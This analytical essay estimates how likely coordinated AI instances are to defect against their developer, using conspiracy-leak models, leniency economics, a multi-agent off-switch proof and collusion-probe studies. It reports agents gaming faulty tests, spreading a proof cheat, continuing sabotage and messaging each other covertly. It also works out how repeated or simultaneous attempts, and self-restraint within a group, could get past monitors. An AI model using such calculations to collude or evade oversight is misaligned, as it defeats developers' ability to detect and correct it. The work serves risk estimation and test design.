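Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, calculated how long conspiracies of different sizes could stay secret. The model assumes that any member can expose the conspiracy, on purpose or by accident, that a single leak is enough, and that members leak independently of one another. Let *N* be the number of members and *r* the chance that a given member leaks within a year. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then:

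*φ* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

Grimes treats *φ* as the average number of leaks per year, which makes the chance of exposure within *t* years:

*L* = 1 − e^(−*φt*)

This formula holds only if the group stays the same size. The chance that a secret has come out cannot fall over time, but the original paper also applied the formula to groups whose members gradually die, and found that their chance of exposure would peak and then fall. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixes this error by replacing *φt* with the integral of *φ* over time. The results for groups of constant size did not change. Since *φ* cannot exceed 1, the formula also puts the chance of exposure within a year at no more than 63 percent, even for a million careless members, so it is best suited to small leak rates.

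To estimate *r*, Grimes used three conspiracies that insiders had exposed. The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program stayed secret for about six years. If all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew about it, *r* was at least 4 in a million. The estimate from a scandal over unsound forensic tests at the FBI, which involved about 500 people and also lasted six years, is 60 times as high. A group that wants to keep its risk of exposure below 5 percent for ten years can have up to 1,257 members under the lower estimate, but only about 20 under the higher one.

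Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that nobody can count the conspiracies that never came out, so little can be inferred from the exposed ones about how often secrets survive. Grimes concedes that this may bias the estimate of *r* upward, but thinks the generous headcounts more than offset this bias. Hagen also points out that a leak does not always expose a conspiracy. In one of Grimes's own cases, the FBI scientist who revealed the forensic scandal had first written hundreds of letters to superiors, who ignored them.

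A conspiracy may also need secrecy only until it achieves its aim. The attack on Hugging Face lasted only days, so leaks that usually take years to happen would hardly have threatened it.

A group can reduce its risk further by telling few of its members what they are working on, since only those who know the secret can reveal it. AI agents may be well suited to this, because an instance that others use as a tool may not learn anything it could report. Anthropic observes that agents already work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must deal with one another as long-lived peers.

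### Whether copies leak independently

Nobody has measured *r* for AI instances, and copies of a model are unlikely to leak independently. Suppose fifty instances know of a plan that would succeed 20 percent of the time if it stayed secret, and each has a 2 percent chance of exposing it before it is carried out. If they decide independently, at least one of them exposes the plan 64 percent of the time, and the chance of success falls to about 7 percent. If they all make the same decision, the plan is exposed only 2 percent of the time, and the chance of success stays close to 20 percent. A developer that relied on Grimes's model would probably overestimate the chance of a leak.

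Copies might all confess instead of all defecting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, observed both extremes after giving agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a rule. Agents could see that a teammate had broken the rule and that the system had accepted the result. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In a similar experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, 94 percent of the agents that saw the system accept a teammate's cheating broke the rule themselves.

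A group's size has much less effect on its chance of exposure when its members are copies that behave alike. If a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that all of a model's instances would report a plan and a 50 percent chance that none would, it should put the chance of exposure at 50 percent whether the group has two members or two thousand.

This also lets the developer investigate in a way that police cannot with human conspirators. The developer can repeatedly put a fresh copy in a staged version of the situation and see whether it reports the others. The copy cannot reveal a real plan, because it has no access to the other instances' contexts. Its behavior is also informative only if it does not recognize the test.

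### Agents that object

But copies do not always behave alike. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which Google DeepMind published in September 2026, describes 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro that split into those that cheated and those that tried to stop them. The agents had to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, and their instructions forbade cheating. They had a public message board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs.

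According to *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), the agents had solved 37 problems after 57 minutes, when one of them found a way to get false proofs accepted. The library automatically published every accepted proof, so other agents could learn the method from it. Within another 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Nine of the 100 agents used the cheat readily, and five did so after hesitating. Another 24, or 63 percent of the 38 agents that knew about the cheat, refused and raised objections. The other 62 never noticed it. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the behavior recurred in independent runs.

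The five that changed their minds had seen cheaters go unpunished, and one concluded that the warning in its instructions was a bluff. They were also losing to the cheaters, because the first accepted proof of a problem closed it to everyone else.

The objectors had no instructions to police the others. One warned three of its peers privately, filed bug reports and stopped working in protest. Another confirmed that the cheat worked, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left the exercise. Others asked the organizers to take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that several also proposed stronger checks on what a submitted proof established. Clark notes that even some agents that hesitated before cheating sent in technical fixes.

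None of this stopped the cheat, so Grimes's assumption that one leak is enough failed 24 times. The agents could not remove a false proof, block a peer or reopen a problem, and no human was reading their complaints during the run.

Unlike the objectors, none of the agents on OpenAI's message board in July tried to alert a human. DeepMind's agents had an obvious place to complain and a motive to do so, since each false proof took a problem away from the honest agents. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, all stood to gain from the same discovery. Instances may therefore be much less likely to report a defection that serves an aim they share. At least one of DeepMind's agents also guessed that the exercise was a test of alignment, which may have encouraged it to object.

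Objections can still weaken a group by discouraging others from joining. When Vaid showed GPT-5.6 Luna agents the work of six teammates, one of which had cheated, 61 of 80 copied the cheat. When an honest teammate had posted one warning in the group's chat, 12 of 80 copied it, and with two warnings 2 of 80 did. Suppose a plan needs two instances and succeeds 20 percent of the time if the second one joins. If the second instance joined as often as these agents copied the cheat, *p* would be about 15 percent without a warning, 3 percent with one and 0.5 percent with two. The developer's offer of 5 would be enough with either one or two warnings.

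But warnings worked well only if they came early. Once the system had marked the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning, which would put *p* at about 16 percent. This may be one reason objections achieved so little in DeepMind's study, where the library had already published the accepted cheats.

Catching the cheat did not fully stop it from spreading either. In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. A developer that blocks one instance's misconduct may therefore also need to hide it from the others. But these agents were getting around a broken test, and agents could attack their developer's oversight at very different rates.

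The DeepMind researchers argue against cutting off communication between agents. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* quotes them warning that agents without legitimate channels will set up unmonitored ones, and proposing channels that humans can monitor and audit. Such channels would also help a cheat spread, so they are likely to reduce *p* only if someone reads the complaints and acts on them quickly.

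### One failure can end the effort for every copy

A developer that catches one instance defecting can withdraw or retrain every copy of the model. This makes repeated attempts much less valuable than they would be if only the caught instance were affected.

Suppose fifty instances try to defect one after another, each with an independent 2 percent chance of success. If the developer notices every failure and stops the remaining attempts, the chance that any instance succeeds is still 2 percent, because the others never get to try if the first one fails.

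Now suppose that 90 percent of failures go unnoticed. After each attempt, the chance that it has failed without ending the effort is 0.98 × 0.9, or 0.882. The group's chance of success is the sum of the chances that each attempt takes place and works:

0.02 × (1 + 0.882 + 0.882² + … + 0.882⁴⁹) ≈ 17 percent

The table gives the chance of success for other cases:

| Failures that go unnoticed | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
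|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12% | 17% | 17% |
| 99% | 18% | 52% | 67% |
| All | 18% | 64% | over 99.9% |

The number of attempts soon stops mattering unless nearly all failures go unnoticed. If the developer notices about 39 percent of failures and ends the effort each time it does, its offer of 5 remains sufficient against any number of successive attempts. Noticing that share of failures is far easier than catching every attempt.

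Simultaneous attempts avoid this limit, because the developer cannot use one failure to prevent the rest. The chance of success goes back to 64 percent if the attempts are independent, but it is lower if copies tend to fail in the same way. The instances would also have to agree on a time, which is harder if they are isolated. If the developer reacts slowly, they get much the same advantage without having to agree on a time. Fifty one-hour attempts in sequence take just over two days, less time than OpenAI needed to detect the July attack.

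A patient group also has a reason to restrain its own members, because they all share the consequences of a failed attempt. Suppose fifty instances with a shared aim value success at 100 and expect a 20 percent chance of it next month, so the plan is worth 20 to them. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of acting alone before then, and any failed attempt leads the developer to retrain the model, the chance that all fifty wait is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. This lowers the plan's value to about 13, including the small chance that an early attempt succeeds. Copies that always made the same choice would lose much less, because the chance that they all wait would be 99 percent.

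All of this depends on the developer's willingness to bear the cost of stopping a model. After the July attack, OpenAI shut down its unreleased research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, stayed in use. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also seems to have intervened quickly against the agents using a German wiki, as Clark reports that their activity plummeted a day after the company found out. If a model's copies earn most of a company's revenue, the model might reasonably expect the company to respond to one instance's failure with something milder than withdrawing every copy.

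### Leniency for the first to confess

Competition authorities have long tried to break up cartels from within by offering leniency to members that confess. The United States has done this since 1978 and expanded its program in 1993. Since then, the first firm in a price-fixing cartel to come forward can avoid criminal penalties, even after an investigation has begun, as long as the authorities cannot yet prove their case. In 1999, the French company Rhône-Poulenc helped US authorities break up a vitamin cartel and paid no fine, while Hoffmann-La Roche paid $500 million and BASF paid $225 million.

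*Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) models the choice that such firms face. The authority can convict all the firms if one reveals what it knows, but otherwise it may fail to prove its case. Suppose the full fine is 100 and the authority proves its case in 40 percent of investigations without a confession. A firm under investigation faces an expected fine of 40, so confessing in return for a guaranteed fine of 20 looks attractive, leaving aside the profit from colluding for longer. If only one cartel in ten is investigated, the expected fine before an investigation opens is 4, and the same offer is unattractive. In Motta and Polo's model, leniency therefore works only if firms can still get it after an investigation has opened.

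Leniency can also encourage collusion, because firms know beforehand that they can avoid the full fine. Motta and Polo find that leniency is still worthwhile when an authority lacks the resources to deter cartels altogether. But if the authority has very few resources, leniency fails because firms with little fear of conviction have no reason to confess.

The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo considered rewarding informers instead of only reducing their fines. Motta and Polo think that rewarding firms for exposing a cartel they belonged to would generally be politically infeasible. A developer would probably face fewer objections to rewarding one of its own AI instances for informing on the others.

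Such an offer could be very effective against selfish instances. If fifty of them together have a 20 percent chance of winning a prize of 100 and would share it equally, each expects to get 0.2 × 2, or 0.4. Any credible reward above 0.4 for the first to confess gives each of them a reason to betray the rest, so the developer could break up the group with a reward less than a tenth of its original offer of 5.

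Shared aims remove most of this pressure. If every instance wants the same change in the world, the plan is worth 20 to each of them, so a payment of 5 is too small. Making them afraid that another instance will confess first doesn't help either. A cartel member whose rival confesses first pays the fine while the rival goes free, but an instance with a shared aim gains just as much when another copy receives the payment. If it thinks there is an even chance that another copy will confess, keeping silent is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20, or 12.5, while confessing is worth only 5. The developer would have to offer more than 20, as it would to a reviewer that shared the aim of the instance under review.

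An informer also needs evidence to reveal. Motta and Polo assume that each firm has some against the others, such as letters or minutes of meetings. An agent that had read OpenAI's message board in July could have provided plenty of it. But an instance that coordinated tacitly, by acting at the same obvious moment as its copies, might know only its own part.

A developer could make the offer without knowing what its instances want, because it has to honor the offer only if one of them produces evidence. Motta and Polo's result suggests that the best time to make it would be after the developer has found signs of misconduct and told the instances that it is investigating.

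### Payment for revealing past collusion

One proposal is for the developer to make such an offer to a misaligned model it has already withdrawn from use. The developer would promise the model some resources in the future in return for reviewing its instances' past work and pointing out where they had colluded to sabotage safety research.

Once a model has been withdrawn, the aims it shares with other instances are less of an obstacle to informing on them, because it no longer has a good way to pursue those aims itself. If its chance of success is close to zero, it may gain more from even a small payment than from staying silent. The developer also needs only one cooperative instance to get evidence, whereas a promise not to defect would have to hold for nearly every instance. The developer can often check the evidence immediately, for example by looking for the flaw that the model says another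 instance hid in a piece of code.

The model may still gain something by staying silent. If a successor shares its aims, and undiscovered sabotage raises the successor's chance of success by 10 percentage points, keeping the secret is worth 10. The model might then reveal a few minor cases of sabotage for the money and keep quiet about the important ones. The model might also invent cases, so the developer should pay only for those it can confirm.

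Leniency also tends to encourage collusion among AI instances. In the running example, defection by a single instance is worth 2. If the model expects to earn 3 by confessing after a failure, defection is worth 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 3, or 4.94, just under the 5 it would get for cooperating. If a confession earns 4, defection is worth 5.92, and the model does better by defecting and then confessing if that fails. The developer could limit payment to collusion that happened before it announced the offer, but later models might learn of the payment and expect the same treatment.

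## From single-instance tests to an estimate for a group

A developer that knows how often one instance succeeds still has to work out what that implies for all the instances it runs. There is an argument that single-instance tests make defection look less attractive to a model than it really is. It has four premises:

1. The estimate should describe the model as its developer deploys it.
2. Deployed instances could share an aim.
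3. Instances that share an aim would do better together than one would alone.
4. A lone instance's score does not reveal how much better.

The score estimates *p*, the chance that defection succeeds, so the argument is mainly about the model's outside option. The argument also applies to the threat point, because a test of one instance cannot measure how much a joint refusal to work would harm the developer.

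### Objections to the four premises

A developer that deploys every instance to work alone can argue that a test without peers describes deployment well enough, but it has to test whether the instances are isolated. Developers and testers have been wrong about this. In July 2026, OpenAI and AISI each ran agents that were meant to work alone, and in both cases agents found places to leave messages for one another.

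Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview relied mainly on monitored use inside the company to address a related worry, that a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. Such use involves many instances at once, but it provides little evidence about joint defection if those instances had nothing to gain from one another.

The premise that instances could share an aim is easier to dispute. Anthropic wrote in the same update that it did not believe Mythos Preview had any significant coherent misaligned goals. Copies of Claude models with conflicting instructions have also sabotaged one another's work. If bad aims arise only in particular circumstances, fifty instances will rarely have the same one at the same time.

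Anthropic describes two ways that context-dependent misalignment could still lead to coordination. The first misaligned behavior could give the model significant control over what it sees in later contexts, or the same triggers could be reliably present in many similar contexts. The July incident at OpenAI seems to have involved both, since many agents faced impossible tasks and read the same message board. The objection still limits the premise, because those agents shared the aim of passing a test, which is a much smaller gain than a model with lasting aims might seek.

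Groups also waste a good deal of effort, so instances would not necessarily do better together. Instances overwrite one another's work and defer to a mistaken majority. They can also be deceived. Anthropic had a model make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the model could in principle identify the liar, but nobody had warned it that a source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent. A developer with access to a group's communication channel could plant false reports in it, though this would probably work less well against newer models.

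The premise still holds for some plans, because a group can waste effort and still succeed, and because some tasks are impossible for one instance. It fails for others, so a developer has to assess each plan separately.

A single-instance score can set a ceiling on the success of repeated attempts, but not on plans that need instances in several positions at once. If one instance succeeds 2 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of fifty separate attempts succeeds is at most 64 percent. A cautious developer could plan for that, but in the running example, agreement creates only 10 units for the two sides to divide, so no offer drawn from them would match a defection payoff of 64.

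This last premise seems the firmest of the four. However, it shows only that a single instance's score is a poor guide to a group's prospects, while the argument is meant to show that the score is always too low. If the developer notices every failure and stops the model after the first one, fifty successive attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

### Safe agents that form an unsafe group

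The argument so far assumes that the instances have aims their developer does not share. But a group can escape oversight even when no member has such an aim. Anderson calls safety properties *non-compositional* when a group can lack them even though every member has them.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for *corrigibility*, the property of allowing human oversight and intervention. It starts from the single-agent model introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017). The agent can act, switch itself off, or ask a human and wait for the answer. The human knows the action's value, but the agent is uncertain about it. Both get that value if the action goes ahead and 0 otherwise. The agent counts as corrigible if it likes waiting at least as much as acting or switching itself off.

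A human who never made mistakes would approve good actions and block bad ones, so waiting could never be worse than acting. The model assumes that the human does make mistakes, and approves an action worth *u* with this probability:

e^(*u*/*β*) / (e^(*u*/*β*) + 1)

The larger *β* is, the more often the human chooses wrongly. Suppose the agent's belief about *u* follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the agent waits exactly when *μ* lies between −*σ*²/(2*β*) and *σ*²/(2*β*). Outside that range, the agent is sure enough of its own judgment that it expects the harm from the human's mistakes to outweigh the benefit of the human's knowledge. If *σ* and *β* are both 1, the range is −0.5 to 0.5.

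Their example with two agents is a firm that may run two advertising campaigns. Each agent controls one campaign, and a single marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. The table shows what each agent expects to get, with agent 1's figure first:

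| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 is in the same position as when it is tested alone. It gets 0.49 by asking and 0.48 by launching, so it asks. Agent 2 would also ask if tested alone, so a tester who examined them one at a time would find both corrigible.

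Now suppose both campaigns are possible and agent 2 asks. Agent 1 prefers to launch, because asking would let the manager run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching, with 0.10 instead of 0.03. Both agents therefore launch without asking. This is the only pair of definite choices in which neither agent would gain by changing its own choice, although both would expect more if both asked.

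In general, an agent's decision to act depends on how much its action adds to what the other agent is already doing. If the values of the two actions add up, the other agent doesn't affect this decision, and a group of any size is corrigible whenever its members are. The result can change if the two actions are worth an extra 0.15 when they occur together. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 waits when it is alone, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If it expects the other agent to act, its action is worth 0.55, and it acts without asking.

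The agents in the advertising example disagree about which campaign is better, but copies with the same information might not. The example with the extra 0.15 does not require disagreement, since two copies that both value each action at 0.4 would each act if they expected the other to.

The proof covers two agents that choose at the same time, cannot communicate and know each other's fixed beliefs. It also assumes that the agents and the human receive the same actual payoff. Communication might help the agents agree either to wait or to act. The failure disappears when actions are worth something only in combination, as in a plan where every step is useless without the others.

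Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining two actions, and regard it as the norm. Their examples involve agents close to the point where they would stop asking even alone, and differences as small as 0.02 decide the outcome. Nobody knows how often deployed models are that close. But the result means that a developer needs group tests even for a model it has good reason to trust. The agents are not colluding, so a monitor looking for collusion could miss the problem.

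### When a group estimate is too high

Group estimates can also be too high. The simplest way to overestimate is to assume that every instance takes part and that their attempts are independent. Testers can also inflate the estimate by telling the agents to cooperate or by removing the safeguards that would normally stop them.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) shows how much an instruction matters. Committees of three to eight agents, all running on the open model Qwen3-14B, discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. The evidence favored one option. In 1,000 committees, some members received a private instruction to steer the group toward the other option without being noticed. In 41 percent of these committees, all the instructed members voted for that option. When members instead had a preference for that option that they could state openly, all of them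 voted for it in 1 percent of committees.

In other committees, the private instruction also let the agents decide for themselves whether to go along. Of these 2,362 agents, 1,802 (76 percent) either agreed in private or voted for the favored option, and 674 (29 percent) did both. The share that joined therefore depends on whether joining requires one of these acts or both. For the earlier plan, which needs two instances and succeeds 20 percent of the time if the second one joins, *p* would be 15 percent using the first share and about 6 percent using the second. Even the lower share is probably too high for instances that have to think of colluding themselves, because these agents were given the idea, a motive and partners.

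Removing safeguards is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it is a mistake to use the result as an estimate of *p* in deployment. OpenAI's experiments after the July incident suggest that misconduct can be much rarer there.

### What developers measure now

As of late August 2026, developers had published very few group tests. Anderson found only one in the system cards that developers release with their models, apart from some basic tests of multi-agent ability in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. This count seems slightly too strict, because the earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6 also compares a group with a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic reports a score of 86.57 percent for several agents and 83.73 percent for one. But that comparison measures how well agents do an assigned task, not whether they would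 work together against their developer.

Anderson had in mind Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which models run competing businesses. Anthropic reports that an early version of Mythos Preview was much more aggressive in its business practices than Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Anderson says that Claude models began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in the test after Anthropic introduced training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. The behavior disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. The test can therefore detect a change in how willing models are to collude. However, the models are told to maximize profit, and their victims are other businesses rather than the developer.

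Anthropic's risk reports deal with collusion more directly. The February 2026 report and the April update each have a section called "Limited opportunity for collusion". The April section addresses the risk that Claude models that grade or monitor Mythos Preview might hide evidence against it. Anthropic considers this unlikely. Its researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts themselves and saw no sign of deliberate tampering. They had selected a substantial minority of those transcripts without relying on the models' scores.

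Anthropic also ran a few small tests in which a model acted as monitor and might have been inclined to overlook another instance's misconduct. The model did nothing concerning. Anthropic acknowledges that another model wrote the scenarios, that they were probably not very realistic, and that Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the grading. The tests address one instance covering for another, but not instances pooling findings or attacking together.

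Another test in the April update comes close to measuring joint action without running two instances together. An outside partner asked an early version of Mythos Preview to continue AI research in which small acts of sabotage had already begun. The model was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to actively continue the sabotage. The testers had written the earlier steps themselves, but an instance that takes over such work from another instance would be in much the same position.

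Anthropic's April update also says that agents that very rarely misbehave can help supervise other agents, provided that their failures are independent. This assumption about coordination affects the whole estimate, and earlier sections showed that it often doesn't hold for copies.

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), Anthropic argues in its August 2026 risk report that a model trying to cause harm would probably try several times, that many of those attempts would occur where Anthropic monitors, and that Anthropic would probably detect at least one and limit the damage. Anthropic applies this argument to harm it could reverse, and separately considers irreversible threats, such as a model copying its own weights to outside computers.

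That restriction is important. If each failure has a one in ten chance of being noticed and fifty independent attempts fail, the developer has a 99 percent chance of noticing at least one. But there is still a 17 percent chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer notices anything. Late detection helps if the developer can undo the harm, but it does little good once the weights have been copied out of the developer's control.

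*Anthropic Risk Report*, a blog post by thezvi (2026), gives another reason to doubt the argument. A dangerous attempt might look much like the milder misconduct that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If so, noticing it would not lead anyone to stop the model. The post also points out that Anthropic did not learn of three intrusions into real websites, made during its own tests, until it reviewed old records after the events at OpenAI.

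Anthropic itself has become less confident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in the February report. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes its increased uncertainty to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

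### What a group test has to fix

A group of ten instances can behave quite differently from a group of eighty, so testers should try at least two sizes. They should count each group as one result, however many instances it contains, because the instances influence one another. Group tests therefore require many instances. To be 95 percent confident that a group succeeds less than 5 percent of the time, testers would need 59 runs with no successes, or 2,950 instances if each group has fifty.

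Testers also have to decide how much contact to allow between instances, and they learn the most by repeating the test with no contact, with shared files only, and with open messages. The differences between the results show how much a developer would gain by isolating its instances. If shared files alone produce nearly the same result as open messages, blocking messages will achieve little.

Controlling for computing power takes two comparisons. Comparing the group with a single instance that has the group's entire budget shows whether dividing the work helps. Comparing the group with the same number of instances working separately shows whether contact between them helps. Anthropic's search for software flaws included no clean version of either comparison.

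When testers measure agents' willingness to collude, they should not instruct them to do it. They can put the agents in a situation where acting together would benefit them, then count how many join, how many refuse and how many report the others. Testers should count refusals and reports separately because only a report helps the developer stop the agents that join. The incentive should resemble one that instances encounter in their work, such as a task they cannot complete within the rules.

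Ability needs a separate score, which testers can get by telling the agents to collude and measuring how often they get past the safeguards the developer actually uses. If a plan needs one willing partner, multiplying the willingness and ability scores gives a first estimate of *p*. The estimate will be too low if willingness rises once the agents see that a plan works, as it did among OpenAI's agents in July, so a test should also measure willingness after the agents have seen one of them succeed.

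### Detection scores that come from the test's design

A developer also needs to know how often it would detect a joint attempt, and high scores on detection tests can be misleading. One promising method uses a *probe*, a small program trained to recognize patterns in a model's internal activity. A probe might detect that an agent is colluding even if its messages look innocent. The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen colluder a higher score than a randomly chosen non-colluder. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5.

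Published probes for collusion had scored close to 1. Mohsin and Rahman suspected that this was because the earlier tests instructed every colluder, but no honest agent, to collude. A probe could get a perfect score by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction and refused to follow it. The published method could not tell these refusers from colluders (it scored 0.46). A second published detector, which they rebuilt, flagged 88 percent of colluders and 85 percent of refusers.

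Mohsin and Rahman then trained a stronger probe with refusers among the examples of innocent agents. It separated the two groups perfectly, but the refusers' instructions contained a sentence saying they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instructions and private messages and reran the probe on the same public messages, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The score also fell in a code-review task and with two other models, to between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of the drop may have occurred because the probe's training data included no inputs without instructions.

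The timing of a test can also inflate a detector's score. After the vote, a detector can identify the colluders by their votes for the option they were pushing. A rule that did only this scored 0.99 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Scores for language models that read the public discussion fell from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it. In 57 percent of attempts, no colluder had argued for the option in public before the vote, so the discussion contained little evidence of collusion.

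The agents' internal activity does seem to contain some information about their decisions. Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe only on agents that had received the same instruction and had chosen whether to join. The probe scored 0.73 after they removed the instruction. In a test closer to the case that worries developers, they trained the aim of colluding into a model's weights and gave no instruction. Probes distinguished these agents from honest ones with a score of 0.995, though the probes may have detected some other trace of the training.

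The probe trained on free choices, used as a monitor, caught 45 percent of attempts when the researchers set it to raise a false alarm for 1 percent of innocent groups. If one group in a thousand colludes, the developer would get about ten false alarms for every thousand groups, and only about one alarm in 23 would be real. The developer could investigate each alarm, but it could hardly withdraw the model every time. It would therefore act on a smaller share of attempts than the monitor flags, and only the share it acts on reduces the value of defecting.

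### The combined estimate

The running example can now include the similarity of copies and the developer's response to failure. Suppose fifty instances try to defect one after another, each with a 2 percent chance of success. There is an 80 percent chance that they all succeed or all fail together, and otherwise their attempts are independent. The developer notices 10 percent of failures and ends the effort as soon as it notices one.

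If the instances share one fate, the group succeeds 2 percent of the time, the same as a single instance. If their attempts are independent, it succeeds about 17 percent of the time. The combined chance is:

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.169 ≈ 5 percent

With success worth 100 and failure worth 0, defecting is worth about 4.98, just under the developer's offer of 5. The estimate from the single-instance test was 2, which seemed to leave the developer a comfortable margin. Assuming fifty independent attempts would have given an estimate of 64. If the model thought the developer had a 10 percent chance of breaking its promise, the offer would be worth only 4.5, and the model would do better to defect.

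The next table shows how the group's chance of success changes when one input is halved or doubled and the others stay the same.

| Input | Value in the example | Chance of success if halved | Chance of success if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of one instance | 2% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Probability that attempts are independent | 20% | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Share of failures the developer notices | 10% | 7.2% | 3.5% |
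| Number of instances | 50 | 4.8% | 5.0% |

The success rate of a single instance has the largest effect, so single-instance tests remain essential. They also need many more runs than the hundred in the example. Two successes in a hundred runs are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2 to 7 percent, which would put the group's chance between 0.7 and 14 percent. A developer can reduce this uncertainty just by running the test more often. With 20 successes in a thousand runs, the range for the true rate narrows to about 1.2 to 3.1 percent.

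Similarity is harder to estimate, and the group's chance of success can range from 2 to 17 percent depending on it. The form of the similarity also matters. If each situation has its own success rate, as in the earlier example with the same correlation between attempts, the group succeeds at most 4 percent of the time even when no failure is noticed, so the offer is enough.

The number of instances has little effect on the chance of success. Going from fifty to five hundred raises it by about a hundredth of a percentage point, because the developer will almost certainly have noticed a failure by then. For the same reason, the chance falls only slightly if half the instances refuse to take part. Refusals lower it substantially only if the refusing instances also report the others. If their reports doubled the share of failures that the developer notices, the chance of success would fall to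 3.5 percent.

This calculation assumes that the developer has an independent chance of noticing each failure. But if copies use the same approach, a monitor might miss all of their failures or catch them all. If there is a 90 percent chance that the monitor misses every failure and a 10 percent chance that it catches the first one, independent attempts succeed about 57 percent of the time instead of 17 percent. The combined chance rises from 5 percent to about 13 percent. Of the changes considered here, this one seems the most likely to mislead a developer, because the average share of failures noticed is still 10 percent.

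The estimate can fall considerably if failure is worse for the model. If a failed attempt leaves the model 1 unit worse off than in the example, because the developer retrains it, defecting is worth about 4 instead of 5. If it leaves the model 5 units worse off, defecting is worth about 0.2.

All of these figures treat the fifty instances as one party. If they are separate parties that would share the prize equally, success is worth only 2 to each, so each values defection at about 0.1. Offering each instance slightly more than 0.1 would be enough, and would cost the developer slightly more than 5 in total. Offering each instance 5 would cost 250, about fifty times what is needed. In this case, whether the instances are one party has little effect on the total the developer needs to offer, but a large effect on how the developer should divide it.

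The inputs are illustrations, and no developer has published a full set for a real model. Single-instance tests measure success rates like the 2 percent, but usually for one simulated task at a time. Researchers have measured how similar copies' errors are when they answer exam questions or estimate quantities, but not when they attempt to defect. Developers measure how often their monitors flag misconduct staged by testers, but the monitors may catch a model's own attempts at a different rate. Nobody has measured what success or failure would be worth to a model. Of the inputs a developer could measure now, how similar copies' attempts are and how similar the monitor's misses are deserve the most attention, because running the same staged attack many times against the same safeguards would test both.
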